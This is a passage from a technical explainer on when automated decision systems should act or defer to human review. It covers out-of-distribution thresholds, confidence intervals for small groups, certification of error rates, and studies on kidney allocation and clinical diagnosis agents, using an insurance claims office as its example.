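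Balachandran's remedy sets a new threshold from recent cases without knowing which are ordinary. Suppose at most a share π of them are foreign, so at least 1 − π are ordinary. If the threshold flags α × (1 − π) of all recent cases, the false-alarm rate is at most α × (1 − π) ÷ (1 − π) = α, even if every flagged case is ordinary. The method estimates an upper limit for π and lowers the flagged share further to allow for chance.

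In 1,695 tests where the old threshold had clearly become unreliable, the new threshold's false-alarm rate always stayed below the 10% target and averaged 4.2%. In the median test, it caught 67% as many foreign cases as an ideal threshold. But the allowance for chance makes the method unsuitable for the claims office. With 2,000 recent claims and 95% confidence, the allowance is about three percentage points, which exceeds the office's 1% target, so the method would flag nothing. It would need more than 15,000 recent claims to flag any.

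No method can fully solve this problem without labels. If more claims than usual have high scores, ordinary claims may have become stranger, or foreign claims may have arrived that resemble the strangest ordinary ones. Balachandran proves that the recent scores can be identical in both situations, so any rule based on them alone must act the same way in both.

Suppose 5% of recent claims are foreign and score like the strangest 1% of ordinary ones. Claims with such scores now make up 0.95% + 5% = 5.95% of the total. To allow for the possibility that these are all ordinary, the office can flag only 1% of all claims, which catches about one in six of the foreign ones. Having reviewers check a sample of the claims with these scores would show whether they are all ordinary or include foreign ones.

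### Detectors that update themselves

Some detectors are designed to stay current by learning from the new, unlabeled cases they process. Balachandran tested two designs. One adds the most ordinary-looking new cases to its store of ordinary examples. The other adds the most unusual-looking ones to a store of foreign examples and treats later cases that resemble them as foreign.

The second design failed badly when foreign cases made up at most 10% of the total and arrived in bursts. More than 90% of the examples it treated as foreign were ordinary. Its AUROC was on average 0.163 lower than that of the same detector without updates, and 0.114 lower in a repeat with new random seeds. The first design lowered AUROC by less than 0.03 both times.

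The second design fails because it stores a fixed share of every batch, even when the batch contains nothing foreign. The ordinary cases it stores make similar ones look foreign, so it stores those as well. Let ρ be the share of wrong entries in the store. Balachandran found that the share of wrong entries among new additions was close to:

> *a* + *b* × ρ, with *a* about 0.05 and *b* about 0.945

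The store stops changing when this equals ρ, which happens at *a* ÷ (1 − *b*), or about 0.91.

The proposed fix compares each candidate with a fixed set of ordinary cases and stores it only if its p-value is about 0.6% or lower. In the main experiments, the share of wrong entries in the store never exceeded 11.1%. However, the cleaner store did not improve detection, because using the whole false-alarm allowance on the original score caught more foreign cases than splitting it between that score and the store. The experiments therefore support leaving the detector alone over updating it safely. They come from a preprint by one independent researcher, who did not test fraud or medical data.

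A claims office can create a similar loop without any special software. Suppose every year it replaces its past scores with those of the claims that stayed below the surprise threshold. The highest scores are missing each time, so each new threshold cuts off another 1% of what remains. After ten updates, the office would flag 10.5% of ordinary claims, even if the claims themselves had not changed. To prevent this, it should also include in its past scores those of flagged claims that reviewers found ordinary.

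Even with complete updates, the evidence of a change fades, because new p-values become evenly spread again as cases from after the change join the reference set (*When Your Model Stops Working*). The office should therefore keep a copy of the old scores.

### Estimating missed cases

To estimate how many strange claims it misses, the office needs examples of them. It can invent some, such as by combining fields from different claims, or it can hold out a real category. For example, it might remove all bicycle thefts from its records, rebuild the surprise score and threshold without them, and count how many of the thefts the new threshold flags. Reehorst and Schniter ran this kind of test on images, leaving out one of ten categories at a time. They cite the view that this is more realistic than testing with a completely different collection of images.

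If the threshold flags all 50 held-out bicycle claims, the Clopper-Pearson bound puts the miss rate for such claims at no more than 5.8%, with 95% confidence. The bound does not apply to claims involving home batteries or forged invoices, because bicycle claims are not a random sample of all the unusual claims that might arrive.

The miss rate can vary greatly between kinds of strange case. At a 5% false-alarm rate, Reehorst and Schniter's best detector caught an average of 99.3% of photographs of house numbers, but only 54.3% of images from CIFAR-100, a collection of everyday objects and animals much like those it had trained on. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would have caught 76.8%, and a different mix would have changed that figure.

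The choice of test cases can also change which detector looks best. An older detector caught only 91.9% of the house numbers but 59.8% of the CIFAR-100 images. The office should therefore test several kinds of strange claim, including some that differ only slightly from ordinary ones, and record a separate miss rate for each.

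## Cases with too little supporting evidence

A claim can pass both thresholds even though little evidence supports the model's output. The office may have decided too few similar claims to know how often they are valid. Or it may have decided hundreds of them, but the new claim's file lacks the document needed to decide it.

The model's confidence can be high in both situations. A decision tree, for example, sorts past claims into groups with a series of yes/no questions and reports the share of valid claims in the new claim's group. If the group contains three past claims, all valid, the tree outputs "pay" with a confidence of 1.00, as it would for 300 out of 300. When a field is blank, many programs fill in an average or a "no". If "signs of slow seepage" is blank and the program enters "no", the model receives the same inputs as for a burst pipe and gives the same confidence.

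A surprise threshold can miss both problems. The filled-in file looks ordinary, and so may a kind of claim the office has always refused. The office may have hundreds of past examples of such claims but, because of selective labels, almost no verified outcomes.

### How many similar cases are enough

The Wilson interval, published in 1927, gives the range of true rates that fit a small number of past cases. Suppose a share *p* of *n* similar past claims were valid. The interval contains every true rate *r* for which:

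> |*p* − *r*| ≤ *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

The square root is the standard deviation of the observed share when the true rate is *r*, and *z* is 2.576 for 99% confidence. Solving for *r* gives the two limits:

> (*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

A simpler textbook formula uses *p* instead of *r* in the standard deviation. Its interval has zero width when all cases agree, so three valid claims out of three would give a rate of exactly 100%, with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval for the same three claims runs from 31% to 100%.

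The office can then act only if the whole interval lies on one side of its decision cut-off. Suppose it pays when the probability that a claim is valid is at least 2/3. If all *n* similar claims were valid, the lower limit is *n* ÷ (*n* + *z*²):

> 13 claims: 13 ÷ (13 + 6.635) = 0.662
>
> 14 claims: 14 ÷ (14 + 6.635) = 0.678

Thirteen claims are not enough, because the true rate could still be just below 2/3. Fourteen are. Each exception raises the number:

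| Invalid claims among the similar ones | Similar claims needed for a cut-off of 2/3 | Similar claims needed for a cut-off of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 60 |
| 1 | 19 | 79 |
| 2 | 24 | 96 |
| 5 | 38 | 143 |

The office's costs for a wrong payment led to a cut-off of 0.98, which would require 326 similar claims without an exception. The rule is therefore practical only with a moderate cut-off or large groups of similar claims.

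The Wilson interval is an approximation, and it can be too narrow in small groups. If all four similar past claims were invalid, the upper limit for the share of valid claims is 0.624, so the office would refuse the new one. But if the true share of valid claims were exactly 2/3, four invalid claims in a row would occur 1.2% of the time, and a 99% interval should allow only a 0.5% chance of error on each side. With the exact Clopper-Pearson limits, the office would need five invalid claims out of five to refuse.

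### Routing donated kidneys

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) applies this rule to kidneys from deceased donors. In the United States, the organisation that recovers a kidney offers it to patients in a fixed order of priority. If many refuse, the kidney deteriorates, and nearly 30% of recovered kidneys are never transplanted. The organisation can instead place a kidney out of sequence, which is faster but bypasses patients with higher priority.

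The researchers predicted whether anyone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They set the cost of keeping a kidney in sequence when nobody accepts it early at 1, and the cost of bypassing patients unnecessarily at 0.5. If *p* is the probability of early acceptance, the cheaper choice is:

> keep in sequence if 1 − *p* ≤ 0.5 × *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3

The 0.5 is a judgement about fairness, and a different value would move the cut-off.

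Their records covered 143,821 kidneys from 2016 to 2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025. They used 70% of the donors for training, 15% for calculating the intervals and 15% for testing. From the training kidneys they built a decision tree and a random forest, which combines many trees, and kept 80 rules from the forest. A typical rule covers kidneys with good overall quality but a high level of creatinine, a waste product whose buildup signals poor kidney function. They calculated a 99% Wilson interval for each tree group and forest rule. If a kidney matched several forest rules, the researchers took the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. If it matched none, they set the interval to 0 to 1.

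The combined system, called the Arbitrator, acts if the intervals from the tree and the forest rules are both entirely on the same side of 2/3, or if only one of them is entirely on one side. It deferred 6.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys and resolved the rest. For 1,043 of the deferred kidneys, neither interval was entirely on one side, and for the other 350, the two intervals supported opposite actions. The researchers intend human experts to decide these cases, but instead of testing human review, they used XGBoost, a more complex model.

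| What the intervals supported | Share of test kidneys | Arbitrator's accuracy | XGBoost's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action from both | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Action from the tree only | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Action from the forest rules only | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Deferred | 6.5% | – | 70.4% |

XGBoost was more accurate on the deferred kidneys than on those that only the tree or only the forest rules resolved. This can happen because the interval describes a group's average rate, not the reliability of each prediction. For example, one tree group had an interval of 0.499 to 0.663. The Arbitrator sends all its kidneys out of sequence, although about half or more of such kidneys found an early taker. That action has the lower average cost for the group but is wrong for most of the kidneys in it. The 93.5% therefore measures how often the system had enough past cases to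 choose, not how often it could choose accurately. Acting only when both methods agreed would have resolved 79.4% of kidneys and cut the average cost per kidney from 0.143 to 0.135, compared with 0.131 for XGBoost alone.

### Past placements as the standard

Early acceptance depends on which kidneys surgeons are willing to take, and this changes over time. It fell from 71.8% in 2016–2019 to 57.8% in 2023–2025. The test kidneys came from the same years as the training kidneys, so the results do not show how the rules would perform next year. The tree group with the interval of 0.499 to 0.663 covers only kidneys recovered up to 2019, so no new kidney can fall into it.

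Pollack and colleagues excluded 16,056 kidneys from donors whose records showed out-of-sequence placement. These probably included many that the organisations considered hard to place. For 22.8% of donors, the records showed exactly one early acceptance but not for which kidney. If surgeons transplanted both kidneys, the researchers counted both as accepted early.

Two kidneys from one donor are not independent evidence either. If both kidneys from a donor always had the same outcome, 14 kidneys from seven donors would count as only seven cases, and the lower limit would be 0.51 instead of 0.678. The researchers consider this problem mild in large groups.

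The Arbitrator flagged 70.1% of the discarded test kidneys that met a common quality standard. Pollack and colleagues suggest that patients could have received these kidneys, but a flag does not show that anyone would have accepted the kidney out of sequence. Of the kidneys that were accepted early, the same policy would have unnecessarily sent 17% out of sequence.

To avoid repeating past habits, the researchers had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare the 113 rules behind the resolved cases with medical literature. The agent chose 18 research papers and two guidance or monitoring documents. It recommended keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. If an organ organisation's office followed this advice, 81.0% of all test kidneys would remain eligible for automation. The agent flagged rules more often where only one method had supported the action, and 32.4% of those kidneys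 would go back to review, compared with 10.0% where both methods had.

Six of the eight reversals concerned high creatinine. Surgeons have often refused kidneys from donors with high creatinine, but recent studies suggest that some work well after transplantation, so the agent proposed keeping them in sequence. However, the studies measure how long transplanted kidneys last, while the rules predict whether surgeons accept them. If surgeons continue to refuse these kidneys, keeping them in sequence could lead to more discards. The audit is also only a demonstration. The agent chose its own papers and criteria, the instructions encouraged it to keep or reverse rules, and no doctors checked the results.

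### What counts as similar

The usefulness of a Wilson interval depends on which past cases are counted. Suppose the office has 200 past claims for kitchen leaks, of which 170 were valid. The 99% interval is 77% to 90%, so the office would pay a new claim at a cut-off of 2/3. But 160 of the 200 were burst pipes, of which 158 were valid, and 40 were slow leaks, of which only 12 were valid. The interval for slow leaks is 15% to 50%, so on these figures the office should refuse a new slow leak claim. The interval for all 200 claims is narrow, but the rate it estimates doesn't apply to slow leaks. Splitting the claims further, by type of pipe and age of the building, might match the new claim more closely but leave only five past cases to count.

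Nearest-neighbour methods have a related weakness. A program that takes the 14 nearest past claims always finds 14, even if the nearest is a poor match. The office should therefore set a maximum distance as well as a minimum number of claims.

Choosing groups after looking at the outcomes can invalidate the interval, just as choosing cut-offs that way does. If the true rate of valid claims is 2/3, the chance that all 14 claims in a particular group are valid is only 0.3%. If the office searches 200 separate groups of this size and rate, the chance of finding at least one with all valid claims is about 50%.

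Decision trees perform this kind of search automatically, because they choose the questions that best separate past outcomes. *Tree-Values* (Neufeld, Gao and Witten, 2021) shows that ordinary confidence intervals for a tree's groups are unreliable when they are computed from the data used to build the tree, and derives intervals that correct for this. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) gives the example of patient subgroups that a tree has picked out, where an ordinary interval cannot distinguish a real difference from noise at its stated confidence.

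Pollack and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the intervals from kidneys they had not used to build the rules. An office can do the same, as long as it does not then redraw the groups to get better intervals. Pollack and colleagues did not correct for having many rules, though. With 80 intervals at 99%, an average of 0.8 will miss the true rate. Separate data also does not fix a poor definition of similarity, since groups of new claims would still include both burst pipes and slow leaks.

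### When the file is incomplete

Counting similar cases does not show whether the new file is complete. One group in Pollack and colleagues' tree contains kidneys whose quality score is either good or unrecorded, so the evidence for a kidney with no score comes partly from kidneys with good scores.

The error guarantees on confidence thresholds have the same weakness, because a low overall error rate can hide a high one among incomplete files, just as it can among small businesses. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for prediction intervals in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*. After a program fills in the blanks, the intervals still contain the right answer as often as promised on average, but less often for some combinations of missing fields. Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) adjust the intervals in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* so that the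 guarantee holds for each combination. An office with only a few important fields could simply exclude any claim missing one of them, such as the repair invoice, from automatic acceptance.

If fixed rules determine the decision, the office can check whether a missing value could change it. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, did this for six medical risk scores. A language model marked each finding in a patient's notes as present, absent or unknown, and ordinary code calculated every possible total. The HEART score for chest pain, for example, counts 0 to 3 points as low risk and 4 to 6 as moderate. A patient with 2 known points and an unknown blood test worth up to 2 more could have a total from 2 to 4, so the system requests the test. With 0 known points, the total could reach only 2, which is still low risk, so the system does not request it.

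This method was right in 99.4% of 1,200 synthetic emergency cases. Asking about every unknown finding was equally accurate but took about twice as many questions. Treating unknown findings as normal reduced accuracy to 91.2% and put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. The synthetic notes were cleaner than real ones, so the accuracy figures are probably optimistic. The recorded facts determined the risk category in only 52% of 584 published case reports.

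When a case file is incomplete, the system often needs to request the missing information, such as an invoice, rather than send the case to a reviewer who would see the same file. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) describes the equivalent choice in medicine. A doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below one threshold, treats if it is above a higher one, and orders a test if it is in between.

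Free-text files are harder, because no list of fields shows what is missing. According to *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026), language models with too little information often reach confident but wrong conclusions. The paper describes a model trained to estimate, before answering, how often it would succeed with the facts it has. The training uses versions of each problem with different facts left out. In some systems, confidence does fall when facts are missing. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) describes a system that judges whether patients suit a medical trial. Its confidence fell only slightly when irrelevant facts were missing, but more when essential ones were, such as the stage of the disease.

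In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) warned five language models that a medical exam question might be missing details. Accuracy hardly changed, and GPT-5's confidence stayed slightly below its accuracy. But the questions still contained all their original facts, so the study did not test how confidence responds when information is actually missing.

### Scoring the evidence with the diagnosis hidden

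Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, a November preprint, score the completeness of the evidence directly. Their agent is a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. Before it submits, the system hides the diagnosis and the reasoning and gives the same model only the collected evidence. The model rates whether this is enough for a diagnosis on five levels, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The system reads the probability of each level and computes:

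> sufficiency score = 0.25 × *p*₂ + 0.50 × *p*₃ + 0.75 × *p*₄ + *p*₅

The method first corrects the probabilities for the model's bias toward certain levels, which it measures with blank inputs. Hiding the diagnosis prevents a plausible but wrong explanation from raising the score.

The main test used 551 hospital cases covering seven common emergencies, and the agent diagnosed 84.0% of them correctly. The researchers compared the score with two others, token probability and agreement. Token probability is the average probability the model assigned to the words of its diagnosis. Agreement measures how similar the diagnoses are when the agent repeats the whole consultation five times.

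| Score | Accuracy when accepting the top half | Largest share accepted at 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence sufficiency | 98.9% | 59.5% |
| Agreement over five runs | 98.9% | 61.3% |
| Token probability | 89.8% | 0% |

The sufficiency score performed as well as agreement while using about 80% less computing per correct diagnosis accepted. When the model instead wrote its rating as a number from 0 to 1, more than 60% of cases scored 1.0 or 0.95. Because of these ties, the share accepted at 98% accuracy ranged from 40% to 60%, depending on how the tied cases were ordered.

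A case file with sufficient evidence can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. In one gallstone case, the evidence scored 0.853, but the first of five runs wrongly diagnosed biliary colic, while the other four correctly diagnosed an inflamed gallbladder. The score could not reflect this instability because it doesn't take the diagnosis into account.

### Certifying a fixed share

Qiu and colleagues decided in advance to accept the top-scoring half of calibration cases and used the score at the halfway point as the cut-off for new cases. When they instead searched for the cut-off with the highest coverage, the accepted test cases missed the accuracy target much more often. The same happened with the other thresholds chosen after seeing the results.

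The test requires the lower Wilson limit on accuracy among accepted calibration cases to be at least 95%. The limit is one-sided with 95% confidence, so *z* is 1.645. With *m* accepted cases and no errors, the limit is *m* ÷ (*m* + *z*²), which reaches 95% at 52 cases. The exact Clopper-Pearson limit reaches 95% at 59. With 150 accepted cases, the Wilson test allows at most three errors and the exact test at most two.

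If the single run fails, the system tests agreement over five runs. If that also fails, every case goes to a doctor. Testing twice on the same calibration cases could raise the risk of a wrong certification from 5% to as much as 10%. Qiu and colleagues noted this and tested a stricter version, which needs 73 error-free cases.

The procedure was repeated on 200 random splits of each collection. A split counts as a false certification if the calibration cases passed but accuracy on the remaining accepted cases was below the target.

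| Collection | Target | Single run certified | False certifications by the full procedure | Everything deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common emergencies | 95% | 98.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 95% | 17.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Nine specialties | 90% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Liver cancer, complete records | 95% | 28.0% | 0% | 72.0% |

The 0% result for the common emergencies was almost inevitable because the accepted half of the collection contained only three errors. Even if all three were among the roughly 125 accepted test cases, accuracy would be about 97.6%. Reusing one small collection cannot show how often the procedure would fail at another hospital.

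In the abdominal-pain cases, accuracy in the accepted half was 96.7% with a single run, which was too close to the target for most calibration sets to pass. Using agreement over five runs raised accuracy to 99.0%, and the procedure usually switched to that method.

### Where everything went to doctors

For the collection covering nine specialties, the researchers lowered the target from 95% to 90% after nothing passed, but every case still went to doctors. Accuracy in the accepted half was 55.5% with a single run. Five runs reached only 63.1% on the subset with complete results, because the small model often lacked the skill to interpret the evidence. In one case of tuberculosis in the nervous system, three runs obtained the positive test result but named three different diseases. With the much larger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the doctor role, single-run accuracy in the accepted half rose to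 86.1%, which was still too low.

In the 181 liver-cancer cases, the model had to distinguish two types of cancer. With complete records, accuracy in the accepted half was 98.9%, or one error in 91. The procedure still deferred every case in 72% of splits because the calibration set had only 60 accepted cases. With so few, a single error lowers the Wilson limit to 92.9%. These deferrals were due more to a shortage of past cases than to a poor model. But all 91 accepted patients had the more common cancer, and the model's accuracy over all 181 cases was no better than that of a search for cancer terms in the imaging reports.

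When the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions from the reports, accuracy in the accepted half fell to 94.5%, and the procedure deferred everything in 98.5% of splits. Without any imaging, accuracy fell to 84.6%, and the procedure deferred everything in every split. Repeating the consultation did not help, because the model tended to make the same mistake each time.

In these tests, the certification step, not the sufficiency score, stopped the errors. Each version of the records had its own cut-off, so the top-scoring half passed even when every file lacked imaging. The results do not show whether a cut-off set on complete records would catch incomplete ones that arrive later. A larger collection of 514 liver cases gives a little evidence that it might. None of the 11 patients with no imaging reports in the period studied scored in the top half.

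## Applying both thresholds together

The office certified its 0.95 confidence threshold without a surprise check, and it set the surprise threshold without looking at errors. When the office uses both thresholds, it accepts a different set of claims, so the certificate no longer applies.

Suppose the office allows a false-alarm rate of 4%. The surprise threshold then flags about 80 of the 2,000 calibration claims, and 40 of these are among the 1,000 that scored at least 0.95. The effect on the certificate depends on how many of the 40 the model got wrong.

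| Claims the surprise check removes | Errors among accepted claims | Past error rate | Bound at 95% | Meets the 2% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 1,000 | 1.20% | 1.94% | Yes |
| 40, all correct | 12 of 960 | 1.25% | 2.02% | No |
| 40, including 1 error | 11 of 960 | 1.15% | 1.89% | Yes |
| 40, including 6 errors | 6 of 960 | 0.63% | 1.23% | Yes |

In the second row, the model makes the same 12 errors, but the office must fall back to a confidence threshold of 0.99, and coverage drops from 50% to less than 30%. With 12 errors, the office needs at least 969 accepted claims to certify a 2% error rate, so it can lose at most 31 correct ones. A false-alarm limit of 1% would be safe, because it would flag only 19 calibration claims.

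The office should therefore apply the surprise check first, then certify the confidence threshold on the claims that remain. It can use the same 2,000 claims for both steps if it fixes the false-alarm limit in advance, because the surprise threshold *s* is then the score at a fixed position in the sorted list. As with confidence cut-offs chosen by position, the Clopper-Pearson formula still works if the office leaves out the claim at *s*. If the office tries several surprise thresholds and keeps the one that leaves the fewest errors, it has to correct for the search.

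A valid certificate covers only claims from the same source as the calibration set. Suppose 10,000 ordinary claims and 100 foreign ones arrive, and the model is highly confident about all the foreign claims but wrong about half of them. The surprise check catches 60 of the 100 foreign claims. It also removes 4% of the ordinary claims that would have been accepted, and the model was right about all of these.

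| Rule | Accepted claims | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 5,100 | 110 | 2.2% |
| Both thresholds | 4,840 | 80 | 1.7% |

The check that cost the office its certificate on ordinary claims brings the error rate for this mixture back below 2%.

### The best rule when some claims are foreign

Suppose the office knew exactly how common each kind of claim is among ordinary claims (*f*) and among foreign ones (*h*), and that a share π of new claims is foreign. Let *q* be the probability that the model's output is right if the claim is ordinary, *L* the cost of a wrong output on an ordinary claim, *F* the average cost of accepting a foreign claim, and *R* the cost of a review by a perfect reviewer. Accepting a certain kind of claim is at least as cheap as reviewing it when:

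> (1 − π) × *f* × (1 − *q*) × *L* + π × *h* × *F* ≤ ((1 − π) × *f* + π × *h*) × *R*

Dividing by (1 − π) × *f* and rearranging gives:

> (1 − *q*) × *L* + (*F* − *R*) × (π ÷ (1 − π)) × (*h* ÷ *f*) ≤ *R*

The first term is the expected cost of an ordinary error, and the second grows with the density ratio *h* ÷ *f*, which is higher for claims more typical of the foreign source. If there are no foreign claims, the second term is zero and the formula reduces to Chow's rule. If a claim could never come from the ordinary source, the ratio is infinite and the claim always goes to review.

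With one foreign claim per 100 ordinary ones, a review cost of 5, an error cost of 250 and a model that is wrong on half of foreign claims, *F* is 125 and the rule becomes 250 × (1 − *q*) + 1.2 × (*h* ÷ *f*) ≤ 5. The confidence that a claim needs then depends on the ratio:

| Density ratio *h* ÷ *f* | Lowest acceptable confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 0.990 |
| 4 | 0.999 |
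| 5 | None, always review |

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* proves that this form is optimal for three goals. The first is to minimise total cost, as above. The second is to minimise errors on accepted ordinary cases while accepting at least a given share of ordinary cases and at most a given share of foreign ones. The office can use this version without knowing how many foreign claims will arrive. The third is the same as the second, except that it replaces the limit on foreign cases with a minimum share of accepted cases that must be ordinary. The ideal score is always the expected loss on an ordinary case plus a constant times the density ratio, and only the constant and the cut-off differ between goals.

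### How a confidence threshold can fail

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* derives the same kind of rule and shows how badly confidence alone can perform when a category is missing from the training data. Suppose a model routes support tickets to three departments, and the organisation then opens a fourth. One ticket belongs to the new department with probability 0.90, and to the old ones with probabilities 0.09, 0.005 and 0.005. The model divides all its probability among the three departments it was trained on, so its confidence is 0.09 ÷ 0.10 = 0.90, although its answer has only a 0.09 probability of being right. Another ticket has probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for the old departments and zero for the new one. Its confidence is 0.60, so any confidence threshold that accepts it also accepts the first ticket.

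If the three old departments are equally likely, the model's confidence is one third, whatever the probability of the fourth. The paper proves that every fixed confidence threshold disagrees with the ideal detector of the missing category in some cases like this. That detector rejects a case when the model's confidence exceeds the true probability of its answer by more than a certain factor. In the first ticket, the factor is 10. The paper calls this the opposite of a confidence threshold because it rejects high values, but the limit varies by case, and the detector can still accept ordinary tickets with high confidence.

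### Estimating the density ratio

The office does not know what foreign claims look like. *Plugin estimators* proposes two ways around this. The simpler one uses an existing surprise score in place of the density ratio. The paper proves that the extra loss compared with the ideal rule is bounded by the errors in the model's probabilities and in the estimated ratio, so the method depends on how well the surprise score approximates the ratio.

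The second way uses a sample of recent unlabelled cases, some ordinary and some foreign. A classifier learns to distinguish them from past cases, which gives an estimate of how much more common each kind of case is in the recent sample. If a share *m* of the sample is ordinary, then:

> frequency in recent sample ÷ frequency in past cases = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *h* ÷ *f*

Suppose 90% of recent claims are ordinary, and a certain kind of claim is 1.9 times as common among recent claims as among past ones. Then 1.9 = 0.9 + 0.1 × (*h* ÷ *f*), so the density ratio *h* ÷ *f* is 10.

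To find *m*, the method averages the left side over past cases that could not have come from the foreign source, for which *h* is zero. The experiments instead used a random sample of ordinary cases, which works only if foreign and ordinary cases barely overlap. If every foreign claim could also have been an ordinary one, as with forged copies of genuine claims, the average over ordinary claims is 1 whatever the true share, and the result implies that nothing is foreign.

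On ImageNet, the researchers tested the simpler method with eight collections of foreign images, using equal numbers of ordinary and foreign images. The average loss gave an accepted foreign image three times the weight of an ordinary error. With one surprise score, the method did better than confidence alone on five collections and worse on three. Compared with confidence alone, it lowered the loss from 0.241 to 0.145 on photographs of faces but raised it from 0.325 to 0.378 on a collection of difficult foreign images. With another surprise score, the method did worse than confidence alone on all eight collections.

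An older method called SIRC transforms the confidence and surprise scores and then multiplies them. According to the paper, the ideal rule does not have this form. But with the better of the two surprise scores, SIRC improved on confidence alone in seven of the eight collections and was only 0.002 worse in the other. SIRC gained less than the combined rule where the surprise score worked, but lost much less where that score failed.

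### Two gates or one combined score

Two separate thresholds accept a rectangular region of scores, while the ideal boundary slopes. In the example above, suppose the office accepts every claim with a confidence of at least 0.985 and a density ratio of at most 2. It accepts a claim exactly at both limits, although accepting it has an expected cost of 3.75 + 2.40 = 6.15 and a review costs 5. It also reviews a claim with a confidence of 1.00 and a ratio of 2.5, although accepting it would have an expected cost of only 3.00.

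*Reject option models* uses synthetic data to show the advantage of combining the confidence score with the density ratio. The task was to accept at least 70% of ordinary cases and at most 20% of out-of-distribution ones, with as few errors as possible among the accepted ordinary cases. The confidence score alone could not meet both limits. The density ratio alone met them with an error rate of 15.7%. Adding the two with a fixed weight reduced the error rate to 14.3%, and choosing the best weight for the task reduced it to 13.3%. The example did not test separate thresholds on the two scores, so it does not show how much of this improvement they would have achieved.

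An office has practical reasons to prefer two gates to a combined score. It can set the surprise threshold from a false-alarm limit without knowing anything about foreign claims, and it can tell a reviewer which check a claim failed. A combined score needs a weight, and the right weight depends on how many foreign claims will arrive and what they will look like. A badly chosen weight affects every claim, not just those that a badly chosen surprise threshold would flag. A combined score is easier to certify, though, because the office can test its cut-offs in one sequence from strict to loose.

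### Searching over pairs of thresholds

With two gates, the office must choose a pair of thresholds from a grid. The Learn then Test framework treats each pair as one candidate. Suppose the office wants an accepted-set error rate of at most 2% and a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. For each pair, it computes one p-value for each limit and keeps the larger. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this maximum is a valid p-value for the claim that the pair breaks at least one limit. For example, if a pair breaks the false-alarm limit, the p-value for that limit has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or lower, and the maximum cannot be smaller than that p-value. The office therefore needs no extra correction for having two limits.

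Suppose a surprise threshold fixed in advance flags 12 of the 2,000 calibration claims, and that six of the flagged claims scored at least 0.95 and were correct. The p-value for the false-alarm limit is 0.038. The 994 claims still accepted contain 12 errors, which gives a p-value of 0.040 for the error limit. The pair's p-value is the larger of the two, 0.040, so the pair passes if it is the only candidate or comes first in a fixed order, but not with a Bonferroni correction for several pairs.

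Angelopoulos and colleagues studied a similar problem using CIFAR-10. Their system either flagged an image as out-of-distribution or returned a short list of possible answers. They wanted to flag at most 5% of ordinary images and omit the right answer from at most 1% of the lists, with 90% confidence that both limits held. They used 8,000 calibration images and a 1,001 × 1,001 grid of threshold pairs. With a Bonferroni correction for that many pairs, certifying a 2% error rate at the office's 95% confidence level would take 833 accepted claims without an error, compared with 149 for a single pair.

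They instead used sequential graphical testing between neighbouring pairs, which suits the problem because loosening the surprise threshold can only lower the false-alarm rate. Over 1,000 random splits, the method broke a limit in 10% of them, exactly the permitted rate, so it was no stricter than necessary. It also flagged more than 99% of shrunken ImageNet images, but the guarantee doesn't cover this result, which was measured on a single outside collection. The guarantee also doesn't cover a system that acts only when the list contains a single answer, because that system would accept a different set of cases.

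Another approach is to let part of the data decide which pairs are worth testing. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, split the calibration set in two. For the office, the steps would be:

1. On the first part, estimate the error rate, false-alarm rate and coverage of every pair.
2. Discard each pair that another one beats on all three measures. The remaining pairs form the Pareto front.
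3. Order these pairs by their p-values on the first part, from lowest to highest.
4. On the second part, apply fixed-sequence testing in that order.
5. Among the pairs that passed, use the one with the highest coverage.

The tests remain valid because the order depends only on the first part, which is independent of the second. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used the method to speed up a language model, not to set surprise thresholds. They tested it on five text-classification tasks, with three settings that could be combined in 6,480 ways. With a limit on lost accuracy, Pareto testing found combinations that needed less computation than those found by the other methods with a guarantee. Choosing the best-looking combination without proper testing exceeded the limit more often than the permitted 10% of the time.

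Splitting the data can leave a small office with too few claims to certify a threshold. If the office uses half of its 2,000 claims for the search, the other half contains about 500 claims that score at least 0.95, with about 6 errors. The bound on their error rate is 2.4%, so 0.95 fails. About 300 claims score at least 0.99, and the office can certify that threshold only if they contain at most one error. A short list of threshold pairs fixed in advance is a better choice until the office has many more verified claims.

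### ShiftGuard's test of a distance signal

A surprise score might also help on ordinary cases, if the model makes more mistakes on the stranger ones. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested whether adding a feature distance to confidence increases certified coverage. The classifier, a network trained on CIFAR-10, got 92.92% of the 10,000 test images right. The distance measured how far the network's internal features for an image lay from the average for its predicted category. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, it ignored correlations between features.

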